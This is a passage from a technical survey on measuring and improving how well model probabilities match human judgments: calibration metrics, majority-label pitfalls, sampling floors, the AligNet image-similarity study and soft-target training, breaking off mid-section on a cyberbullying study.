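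For each new comparison, the filter predicts the choice and corrects its estimate in proportion to its surprise. With a single unknown difference $d$, whose current mean is $m$ and variance is $v$, the steps are

$$\hat p=\sigma(m),\qquad h=\hat p(1-\hat p),\qquad K=\frac{hv}{h^2v+V},$$

$$m\leftarrow m+K(y-\hat p),\qquad v\leftarrow v\,(1-hK).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person chooses A and 0 otherwise, $h$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the current estimate, and $V$ is the assumed variance of the choice around its predicted probability.

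The filter replaces the logistic curve with a straight line near the current estimate and treats a choice, coded as 0 or 1, as a number with normal errors of fixed variance $V$. The real variance of a choice is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.25 when both options are equally likely. If we start from a standard normal prior and observe one choice of A, $V = 0.25$ gives a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.89, nearly the same as the Laplace approximation. Zhou and Biyik set $V$ to 0.07, which in this one-dimensional example would give a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.73, as if the person had made the same choice several times.

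A setting of 0.07 may still suit their networks, where they tuned it alongside a narrower prior. But the width of the posterior depends partly on tuning, and they found that the method was sensitive to all of its noise settings. After each choice, they also add a little variance to $z$, which keeps the posterior from becoming too narrow and gradually reduces the influence of old choices.

In the filter, $V$ represents choice noise, and the covariance of $z$ represents uncertainty about the preference within the 200 directions. The filter cannot learn a preference that would require the weights to move in some other direction. But it is fast, because it uses each comparison once and never retrains. With 60 comparisons, it took about a fifth as long as an ensemble of five. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples the last layer's posterior by a long random walk, took over 40 times as long as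 the filter. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that it is an open question whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

The filter's posterior is also a normal distribution with one peak, as are the posteriors from the Laplace approximation and from variational inference with a normal distribution. A single peak suits data from one person whose choices are noisy. If half the annotators prefer cautious robots and half prefer fast ones, two sets of weights explain the data, and the peak may fall on a compromise that describes neither group. Zhou and Biyik designed their method for one annotator, and when they tried labels from a crowd, neither their method nor any of the four they compared it with predicted the choices well.

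## How can a model's uncertainty be checked against human judgments?

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. Across all the pairs where it gives option A a 70% chance of being chosen, people should choose A about 70% of the time. The methods in the previous sections all predict probabilities, and the tests below compare those predictions with recorded choices.

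### Expected calibration error

The most common test is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of choices that went to A:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m-\bar q_m\big|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, $\bar q_m$ is the average prediction in the bin and $\bar y_m$ is the share of choices for A in the bin. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance that people choose A for each of 600 pairs, and they choose A 57% of the time. For another 400 pairs it predicts 90%, and they choose A 78% of the time. The ECE is $0.6\times0.03+0.4\times0.12=0.066$.

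The result depends on the width of the bins. Wide bins can hide errors, because predictions that are too high cancel others that are too low. Narrow bins hold few choices, so chance creates gaps between the predicted and observed shares. A perfect prediction of 70% typically differs from the observed share by 0.11 with ten choices in the bin, and by 0.01 with a thousand. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive a bound on the combined error that shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

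*RewardUQ* scores every preference pair in both orders, reversing the label the second time, because datasets usually list the chosen answer first. If we score only that order, the observed share in every bin is 100%. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on each of ten pairs, and a model correctly predicts 70% for the more popular answer each time. In seven pairs the popular answer is the recorded winner, so the model gives the winner 70%, and in the other three it gives the winner 30%. Scoring only the listed order gives this perfect model an ECE of $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$. When both orders are scored, the 70% bin contains seven wins and three losses, and the ECE is zero.

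When each pair is included in both orders, A wins exactly half the time overall. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is therefore perfectly calibrated, although it can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The same is true of any model that always predicts the average win rate, so a low expected calibration error (ECE) means little without a second measure.

### Scores for individual predictions

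Other measures compare the prediction with people's choices one item at a time. Let $p$ be the share of people who choose A and $q$ the model's prediction. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for the two options:

$$(q-p)^2+\big((1-q)-(1-p)\big)^2=2(q-p)^2.$$

Some papers count only one option, which halves the score. The log score is the soft-target loss from the section on training,

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

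Total variation is half the sum of the absolute errors, which for two options is simply $|q-p|$. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=p\ln\tfrac{p}{m}+(1-p)\ln\tfrac{1-p}{1-m}.$$

If people choose A 70% of the time and the model predicts 90%, the midpoint is 80%, the two KL terms are 0.028 and 0.037, and their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0.032. Papers report this quantity in different units. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses natural logarithms in some tables, where the maximum divergence is 0.69, and base-2 logarithms in another, where the maximum is 1. Elsewhere it reports the square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. The divergence in this example would be 0.032 with natural logarithms and 0.047 with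 base-2 logarithms, and the square root of the natural-log value would be 0.18.

The table scores four predictions for a pair on which 70% of people choose A. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Prediction for A | Brier score | Log score | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Choices that match the model's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.021 | 50% (a guess) |
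| 70% | 0 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.032 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.18 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.117 | 70% |

Accuracy is the same whether a model gives the more popular option a probability of 70%, 90% or 100%, and it is highest when the model always picks that option. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, a model that always picks A matches 70% of their choices, while one that picks A at random 70% of the time matches only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$.

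The Brier and log scores are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that predicting the true rate gives the best average score and no other prediction does as well. This holds even with one vote per pair. If we score each vote separately, coded as 100% or 0% for A, the average Brier score is

$$2p(1-p)+2(q-p)^2.$$

The first term is the noise in people's choices, which no prediction can change, and the second is zero only when $q=p$. The log score splits the same way, into the entropy of people's choices and the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$.

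Unlike ECE, these scores penalise the model that always predicts 50%. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, splits the Brier score against human shares into

$$\text{calibration error}-\text{resolution}+\text{variation between items}.$$

Resolution measures how far the model's bins separate items with different choice rates. Suppose 90% of people choose A on half the pairs and 10% do on the other half. The variation between items is $2\times0.4^2=0.32$. The constant model, which predicts 50% for every pair, has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.32. A perfect model has a resolution of 0.32, so it scores zero.

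Kohli also correlates the entropy of the model's predictions with the entropy of people's choices, to test whether the model is more uncertain about items that divide people. This is useful, but entropy is the same at 30% and 70%, so a model could pass this test while giving the wrong answer the higher probability every time.

### Why majority labels give the wrong result

Many evaluations reduce people's votes to a majority label and count the model as right if its top prediction matches that label. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every item, and the model assigns 60% to the more popular option. The model matches the human split exactly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 because its accuracy against the majority label is 100% while its confidence is 60%. A model that assigned 100% to the more popular option would have an ECE of zero.

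Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against majority labels can penalise a model that matches human judgments. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An "oracle" that reported the human vote shares had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 against majority labels, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained on the task. Recalibration cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human vote shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22.

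The choice of reference can also change which model appears better calibrated. Kohli's model trained on majority labels had a lower calibration error than one trained on vote shares when measured against the majority label (0.036 vs. 0.098), but a higher one when measured against the human vote shares (0.090 vs. 0.031). *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) replaces ECE with KL divergence, and *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance alongside majority-label accuracy.

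In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish calibration to the voted label, which is the majority's choice, from calibration to what they call the true label, which is the choice of a randomly drawn annotator. To measure calibration to the true label, they draw a label for each item from the human vote shares, compute the ECE, and average it over 100 draws.

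Tao and colleagues then study temperature scaling, which recalibrates a model by dividing all its scores by one number, the temperature. A higher temperature makes predictions less confident. Fitting the temperature to majority labels tends to give a value that is too low for items where people disagree, because majority labels don't record the disagreement. Tao and colleagues prove this for models that are already more confident on such items than the vote shares justify. They also prove that if a model is about equally confident on clear and divided items, the resulting error on an item never shrinks, on average, as disagreement grows. For example, a model that is always 95% confident is overconfident by 25 percentage points when people split 70 to 30 and by 35 points when they split 60 to 40.

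Tao and colleagues showed the effect in a toy example with three clusters of points, two with unanimous labels and one whose labels split 70 to 30. They trained a small network on the majority labels. Temperature scaling on majority labels then reduced the voted-label ECE from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the true-label ECE from 6.26% to 9.64%. If the clusters are equally large, a completely certain model would have a similar true-label ECE of 10%, because it would be 30 points too confident on a third of the data.

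Avoiding the problem doesn't require many votes per item. In all eight combinations of dataset and model that Tao and colleagues tried, recalibrating on one randomly drawn label per item gave an ECE within 0.6 percentage points of the ECE from using the full vote shares. A preference dataset with a single vote per pair can therefore be used to test calibration, as long as nobody has replaced or filtered the votes to agree with a majority.

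Hanada and Futami have a different goal. They consider tasks such as medical diagnosis, where a correct answer exists and annotators sometimes miss it, and want the model's probabilities to match the hidden correct answers. Suppose an annotator reports a disease in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. If the annotator reports it for 45% of a group, the true rate is

$$\frac{0.45-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=50\%.$$

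They apply this correction within each bin before computing the ECE. It assumes that an annotator's error rates don't vary with the model's prediction. That assumption would fail if cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the annotator. Estimating the error rates without known answers also requires that annotators make their errors independently of one another.

The same choice arises with preferences. In the earlier example of flipped votes, a 74% prediction is calibrated to the recorded votes and a 90% prediction to the intended ones.

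### The sampling floor

Even a perfect model can't match the vote shares of a small group. With five annotators, the share for A can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, so a model that correctly predicts 70% is always at least ten points off. If the annotators vote independently, their share varies around the true rate $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/n$. The Brier score counts this squared error once for each option, so a perfect model's average score is

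$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}=\frac{2\times0.7\times0.3}{5}=0.084.$$

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that sampling annotators adds the same constant to every model's expected squared error. This constant doesn't change which model is best, but it makes the differences between models look small. A model that is off by ten percentage points has a true Brier score of 0.02 but an expected measured score of 0.104, only about a quarter above the 0.084 expected for a perfect model. This matters in practice because two of the datasets the paper uses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, average about four annotators per pair.

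With at least two votes per item, a researcher can estimate the floor and subtract it. If $s$ is the share of an item's $n$ votes that went to A, the average of $2s(1-s)/(n-1)$ over all items is an unbiased estimate of the floor.

Total variation has a floor too, but sampling can change which prediction scores best. Baan and colleagues describe total variation as a proper scoring rule, which is true only if the human shares are exact. When each share comes from a few votes, the best-scoring prediction is the median of the shares that groups of that size produce, rather than the true rate. The table shows this for a true rate of 70%.

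| Annotators per item | Brier score of a perfect model | Total variation of a perfect model | Prediction with the lowest total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.17 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.11 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 70% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence has a similar fault, because a prediction of about 82% minimizes it when it is computed against single votes. Both measures are safe to use with ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item, but the Brier and log scores are better choices for typical preference data.

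Another way to judge a model's score is to compare it with the distance between two groups of people. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation of 0.49 between the labels of a group of language models and those of human annotators. The distance between two groups of the human annotators was only slightly less, at 0.45. This second figure is a useful guide but not a true floor, because both human groups contain sampling noise and a perfect model would contain none.

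### Confidence bounds

Some reward models also give a lower and an upper bound for the choice rate. *RewardUQ* extends ECE to these bounds by penalising them only when the observed rate falls outside. For upper bounds, with $\bar u_m$ the average bound in bin $m$, the error is

$$\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\max(\bar y_m-\bar u_m,\,0).$$

If the upper bounds in a bin average 80% and people choose A 85% of the time, the bin's error is 0.05. If they choose A 60% of the time, the error is zero. For lower bounds, the error is how far the rate at which people choose A falls below the average bound. If the data includes both orders of every pair, the upper-bound and lower-bound errors are equal, because an upper bound of 80% for A over B is a lower bound of 20% for B over A.

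A model could get a perfect score by giving bounds of 0% and 100% for everything, so the width of the bounds also matters. *RewardUQ* therefore counts how often a model is confident and right, and how often it is confident and wrong, where "confident" means the two answers' score ranges don't overlap. Averaging within bins can also hide failures. If the upper bound is 80% for every pair in a bin, and the true rate is 95% for half of them and 55% for the rest, the average true rate is 75% and the measured error is zero, although the bound is wrong for half the pairs.

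### Whole rankings

Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on larger sets of answers. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) define calibration for models that predict a probability for every possible ranking. A model is full-rank calibrated if, across all cases where it predicts the same distribution over rankings, each ranking occurs as often as predicted. They prove that this guarantees calibration on every smaller set, including pairs, and on which answers rank highest, but the reverse does not hold.

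In their counterexample, people are equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of A, B and C. The model gives ABC and CBA a probability of one third each, and the other four rankings one twelfth each. In any pair, each option is preferred half the time, both by people and under the model, so the model is calibrated on pairs. But it predicts that B will come first only 17% of the time, while people rank B first 33% of the time.

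More votes on pairs would not reveal this error. If half of people ranked the answers ABC and half CBA, every pair would still be an even split, but nobody would put B first. Halpern and colleagues train groups of reward models whose votes match human vote shares on pairs, and they point out that pairwise data can't determine preferences over larger sets. A developer who wants to know which of several answers people will like best has to ask people to rank the answers or pick a favourite.

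Calibration is hard to test on full rankings because there are so many possible rankings. Fifteen films can be ranked in about 1.3 trillion ways, so nearly every predicted probability is close to zero, and the ECE is close to zero too, even if the model is poor. Thies and colleagues found that the ECE on a dataset of 15 films stayed near zero even when they tested only the most common rankings, which made up 95% of those observed. They recommend starting with pairs and moving to larger sets only if the model passes. A model with an ECE above about 0.1 on pairs can't be well calibrated on full rankings.

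## What happened when image models were trained on inferred human uncertainty?

Image models often group pictures differently from how people do. A standard image classifier may place a lizard close to plants and fruit because the textures, colours or backgrounds look alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to correct this by training image models on human judgments of similarity. They had only one person's choice for almost every question, so they first estimated how likely other people were to give each answer, then trained the models on those probabilities. The models came much closer to human judgments, but we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from training on probabilities instead of single choices.

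### Picking the odd one out

In the task, a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. Someone shown a suit, a flamingo and a car might pick the flamingo, which implies that the suit and the car are the most similar pair. These choices are about similarity rather than preference, but the same choice models apply.

The data come from *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), which collected 4.7 million responses online from 12,340 people. It used 1,854 images, each of a different kind of object, and the responses cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. A single response doesn't show how people would divide on a triplet. But a model can pool evidence across the triplets people judged, because each pair of images appears together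 in about eight of them and each image in about 7,600.

People disagree a lot on this task. Hebart and colleagues had many people judge some of the triplets, and estimated that a model always choosing the most popular answer would match about 68% of individual responses, compared with 33% for guessing. When the same person saw a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, they gave the same answer about 86% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because some participants may have remembered their first answer, but much of the disagreement still seems to come from differences between people.

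### How VICE turns single choices into probabilities

The image study infers these probabilities with VICE (variational interpretable concept embeddings), a model developed by Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022). VICE describes each object with a few dozen non-negative numbers, which measure properties such as being an animal, being made of metal or being red. It finds the properties that best explain people's choices, without anyone specifying them in advance.

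The similarity $S_{ij}$ of objects $i$ and $j$ is the sum of the products of their numbers, so it is high when both objects score highly on the same properties. The probability that a person considers $i$ and $j$ the most similar pair in a triplet is

$$p(i,j)=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

This is Luce's formula from the first section, with the three pairs as the options.

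VICE doesn't settle on one value for each number. It uses variational inference to learn a normal distribution for it, with a mean and a variance. The prior is a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, a narrow one for properties that an object lacks and a wide one for the rest. To predict how people will divide on a triplet, VICE does the following:

1. Draw a value for each of the three objects' numbers from its distribution, and replace any negative value with zero.
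2. Compute the three similarities and convert them to probabilities with the formula above.
3. Repeat this 50 times and average the probabilities.

The formula accounts for choice noise, and the random draws account for uncertainty about the objects' numbers. Averaging merges the two, so a model trained on the averages can't separate them.

Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues tested VICE on 1,000 triplets, each judged by 25 people. The average KL divergence between people's choice rates and VICE's predictions was 0.100, compared with 0.366 for a model that gives each of the three possible pairs a probability of one third. Even a perfect model would score about 0.04, because 25 votes give only a rough estimate of the true rates.

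VICE's predecessor, SPoSE, uses the same formula with a single best estimate of each number. Its score of 0.103 was not statistically significantly different from VICE's. Most of the information in the soft targets therefore seems to come from pooling choices across triplets, and little from the posterior's width. The width did help when data were scarce, and VICE was clearly better with 5% or 10% of the training data. But the image study used a version of the dataset about three times as large as the one in this test, so the width probably mattered even less there.

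### The hard and soft alignment losses

The next step is to adjust an image model, called the teacher, to agree with people. The teacher represents each image as a list of numbers, and the formula above turns these into a probability $q$ for each pair in a triplet. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues describe two losses. For one triplet, they are

$$L_{\text{hard}}=-\log q_{\text{chosen}},\qquad L_{\text{soft}}=\sum_{\text{pairs}}p^*\log\frac{p^*}{q},$$

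where $q_{\text{chosen}}$ is the teacher's probability for the pair that the participant's choice implied, and $p^*$ is VICE's probability for each pair. Both losses are averages over all the triplets in training.

Suppose a participant picks the flamingo as the odd one out, and VICE estimates that 60% of people would do the same. The teacher's similarities for the three pairs are 2, 1 and 0. In the table, "push" is how strongly each loss raises or lowers a pair's similarity, and it equals the target minus the teacher's probability.

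| Most similar pair | Teacher's probability | Hard target | Soft target | Push from hard loss | Push from soft loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit and car | 67% | 100% | 60% | +0.33 | −0.07 |
| Suit and flamingo | 24% | 0% | 25% | −0.24 | +0.01 |
| Flamingo and car | 9% | 0% | 15% | −0.09 | +0.06 |

The hard loss is 0.41 and makes the teacher more confident in the suit and the car. The soft loss is only 0.02 because the teacher is already close to VICE's estimate, and it makes the teacher slightly less confident.

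If VICE is right, though, the two losses have the same best fit on average, because the THINGS data contain individual choices rather than majority votes. Soft targets have the advantage of being less noisy. The teacher's adjustment fits about 1.3 million weights using only 1,854 images, so a model trained on single choices could easily fit chance patterns in the data. But soft targets pass on any mistakes VICE makes, and they add no new information from people, because VICE learned them from the same choices.

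### From a teacher to ten million synthetic triplets

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match images with their captions. It represents each image as a list $x$ of 1,152 numbers. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues left the model itself unchanged and fitted a linear transform,

$$x'=Wx+b,$$

by minimising the soft loss plus a penalty on $W$. The penalty keeps the transform close to a uniform rescaling, so that images that were neighbours tend to stay neighbours. On held-out THINGS triplets, the teacher's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. The estimated ceiling was 66.7%, so the transform closed almost 80% of the gap.

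The researchers then sorted the roughly 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet into 500 clusters by the teacher's transformed representations. They built ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The resulting synthetic dataset, AligNet, contains the teacher's probabilities for every triplet and no human judgments.

Finally, they trained other image models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The students included ordinary classifiers, a captioning model, a smaller SigLIP, and DINOv1 and DINOv2, which learn from images without labels. They trained all of each student's weights, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values. They also divided the student's similarities by 100 before converting them to probabilities, so getting probabilities from a trained student requires the same division.

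### Agreement with new human judgments

To test the students, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected a new dataset called Levels from 473 people, and five people judged each triplet. Coarse triplets show objects from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The table gives the range across seven students, with accuracy measured against the most common answer. Its figures come from the appendix to the study's longer preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024).

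| Triplets | Students before training | Students after training | One person against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| Fine | 41% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70% to 94% | 93% to 94% | 89% |

The largest gains were on coarse triplets, which resemble the random triplets in THINGS. Most students also improved on fine triplets, but DINOv1, the best of them before training, did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 61% on coarse triplets without special training.

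The trained student models scored higher than humans on coarse and boundary triplets, but the two scores aren't comparable. Suppose 60% of people choose one image and 20% choose each of the other two. A model that always chooses the most popular image would match the most common answer of five people about 77% of the time. One person would match the most common answer of the other four only about 49% of the time, because that person's own choice varies too. A good model should therefore easily exceed the human score.

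The images in Levels also come from ImageNet, so the students may have seen some of them in training, though not people's judgments of them. This overlap probably doesn't explain the coarse result, because the teacher scored 68% on the same triplets after its linear transform, which the researchers had fitted only to THINGS.

### Response times as a check on uncertainty

Levels also records how long people took to answer. People tend to decide slowly when the options are close, so a model that shares their uncertainty should be least certain about the triplets that took longest. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to the three possible pairs, which is zero when the model is sure of one pair and highest when all three are equally likely.

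On coarse triplets, the rank correlation between entropy and response time rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before training to between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. The correlations also rose for fine and boundary triplets. (The preprint's appendix gives correlations close to 0.4 for coarse triplets and about 0.5 for boundary triplets.) This is good evidence that the students learned which questions people find hard, because neither the teacher nor the students were trained on response times.

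Response time is an imperfect measure of uncertainty because it also depends on other factors, such as how quickly a person recognises the objects. Its correlation with disagreement among the five participants was 0.33 on coarse triplets, 0.36 on fine ones and 0.44 on boundary ones. The trained students' entropy tracked response times on coarse triplets better than the participants' disagreement did, but five votes are a crude measure of disagreement, since the entropy of five votes among three images can take only five values.

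A rank correlation also can't show that a student is calibrated. If a student gave 99% to a pair that 80% of people chose, and 85% to a pair that 55% chose, it would be badly overconfident but would still put the two triplets in the right order. A researcher could test calibration directly with the five votes per triplet, by computing the Brier score against the vote shares and subtracting the sampling floor, as the previous section described.

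### Did the human data or the soft targets help?

The appendix tests several parts of the method separately. In one comparison, the students learned from the teacher before it was fitted to human choices. In another, the researchers fitted a linear transform directly to each student, without using the ten million triplets. The table shows accuracy on coarse triplets for three of the students.

| Student | Original | Distillation without human data | Linear transform alone | Full method |
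|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B classifier | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

For all seven student models, the full method scored 8 to 19 percentage points higher than distillation without human data. But the classifier gained 20 of its 32 points just from copying a better model. For the smaller SigLIP, the linear transform alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and the synthetic triplets added only 0.3 points.

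A separate experiment supports the conclusion that human data had an effect. The researchers compared two versions of the ViT-B classifier, one trained with the fitted teacher and one with the original teacher. They picked 200 pairs of images on which the two versions disagreed most and asked 49 people to rate how similar the images in each pair were in content. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the similarities from the version trained with the fitted teacher and −0.12 with those from the other version.

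These results don't compare soft targets with hard ones, because every method in the table uses soft targets. A clean test would fit the teacher once with each loss, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting students. Neither the published paper nor the appendix reports such a test.

The closest match is a single sentence in the methods, which compares the soft loss with the global transform, an earlier method from *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023). The global transform uses the hard loss with the same kind of penalty on $W$. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues report that the soft loss predicts human uncertainty better, but they give no numbers.

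The soft method can be compared with gLocal, a related method that uses hard targets. On Levels, the soft method predicted people's choices, disagreement and response times as well as gLocal or better. However, gLocal has an extra loss that preserves each image's nearest neighbours, which competes with matching human judgments. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues found that gLocal matched human judgments only marginally less well than a transform fitted solely to match them. This finding makes it more plausible that soft targets helped, but the size of their effect is unknown.

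The appendix also describes students trained directly on the THINGS choices, which are hard targets. They matched held-out THINGS choices less well than students trained on AligNet, and in almost all cases they became worse at recognising ImageNet categories from one example. The researchers suggest that hard targets may be partly responsible. But these students also saw 1,854 images instead of over a million, and random triplets instead of ones built from clusters. In another comparison, random triplets alone made students substantially worse at learning categories from one example.

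The same caution applies to the gains on other tasks. After AligNet training, models classified images better from a single example per category in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image models tend to misclassify. Most of the improvement on the single-example tests remained when the researchers repeated them with the original teacher. Fitting the teacher to human choices added a small but statistically significant amount.

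### Context, culture and human error

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context. The models give a pair of images the same similarity whatever the third image is, but people may pay attention to colour when two of the three objects are pink and ignore it when all three are.

They also point out that people's representations may vary between individuals and cultures. VICE assumes that everyone shares one representation, so it treats disagreement between people as noise and can't distinguish a divided group from one whose members are each unsure. The participants were also not a broad sample of humanity. Those in Levels were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 50, recruited through an online platform.

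Finally, people make mistakes, and the researchers doubt that a technical system should match them perfectly. VICE has no flip rate or other allowance for careless answers, so the teacher model would learn any carelessness as human uncertainty and pass it on to every student model.

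## Do soft targets beat hard targets once the model is recalibrated?

The AligNet experiments did not show how much soft targets contributed to the match with human judgments. Other studies have found that training on soft targets brings a model closer to human vote shares than training on majority labels does. But a developer can also recalibrate a model trained on majority labels to make its predictions less extreme, and if that works equally well, there is little reason to retrain on soft targets. In the best test so far, on text classification, recalibration produced most of the improvement, and soft targets added a little more. No published study seems to have run the same test on human preference pairs.

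### Early evidence from image classifiers

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. About 51 people categorised each photograph. The researchers trained eight types of image classifier on the human vote shares and, separately, on the dataset's official labels.

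Soft targets raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar test images. The log score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, improved much more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the other CIFAR-10 images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the least familiar ones. A large improvement in log score with little change in accuracy suggests that soft targets mainly reduced overconfidence, which recalibration can also do.

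In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues took classifiers already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on the 10,000 images, using several kinds of target. The table shows the results for one classifier, VGG. The log score here compares predictions with human vote shares, and lower is better.

| Targets for further training | Log score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.71 |
| Official label for each image | 0.54 |
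| Average vote shares for the image's category | 0.42 |
| Vote shares for the image itself | 0.34 |
| Single labels drawn at random from those shares | 0.35 |

Training on the average shares for each category gave more than half of the improvement over official labels, although these averages contain no information about which images are ambiguous. Single random labels did about as well as soft targets, as theory predicts. The comparison included only training methods, so it doesn't show how well a recalibrated classifier would have done.

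### Soft targets can also correct wrong labels

Some of the benefit of soft targets could come from correcting mistakes, because the votes of 51 people on an image may show that its official label was wrong. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* separates the effect of corrections from the effect of softness by training networks on the original labels, on the majority vote of new annotators, and on soft targets from the same annotators. The difference between the first two results measures the effect of corrections, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of softness.

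An average of six people labelled each image in subsets of two datasets of digits. The majority disagreed with the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and about 33% of the digits in a synthetic, deliberately ambiguous set, whose original labels came from a model. The table gives the range of accuracy gains, in percentage points, across three small networks.

| Images | Gain from corrected labels | Further gain from soft targets |
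|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, annotators divided | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, annotators divided | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Soft targets helped in every group, and on MNIST they account for nearly all of the gain. The objection does hold for the synthetic digits on which people agreed, where corrections account for most of the gain.

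Soft targets also brought predictions closer to people's votes. On MNIST digits that annotators disagreed about, the most capable of the three networks had a KL divergence from the vote shares of 1.66 when trained on majority labels and 0.67 when trained on soft targets. On the synthetic digits that annotators disagreed about, the divergence fell from 0.91 to 0.48. The networks were not recalibrated before these comparisons, so some of the difference may come from overconfidence that recalibration would have removed.

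### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling is the most common form of recalibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced it for neural networks, found that it was the simplest method and often the most effective. If a model gives option $k$ a score of $z_k$, the recalibrated probability is

$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The developer chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the best log score on held-out examples. For a preference pair, the formula reduces to $\sigma(d/T)$, where $d$ is the score difference. A difference of 3 gives a prediction of 95% at $T = 1$, 82% at $T = 2$, and 70% at $T = 3.5$. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

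A single temperature can't correct errors that differ between items. Suppose a reward model gives a score difference of 2 to both a pair of programs and a pair of poems, so it predicts that people will choose the higher-scored item 88% of the time in each pair. If people choose the higher-scored program 95% of the time and the higher-scored poem 70% of the time, the best a single temperature can do is predict 82.5% for both. Soft targets could teach a model to distinguish the programs from the poems, and any advantage that remains after recalibration should come from differences of this kind.

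### The cyberbullying study

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Instagram comments. Five crowd workers rated each comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers kept 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity level. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of these comments.

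The researchers then trained two copies of one language model that differed only in their targets. One copy learned from each comment's majority label (its most common severity level), and the other from the workers' vote shares. They tested both on comments from threads held out of training.

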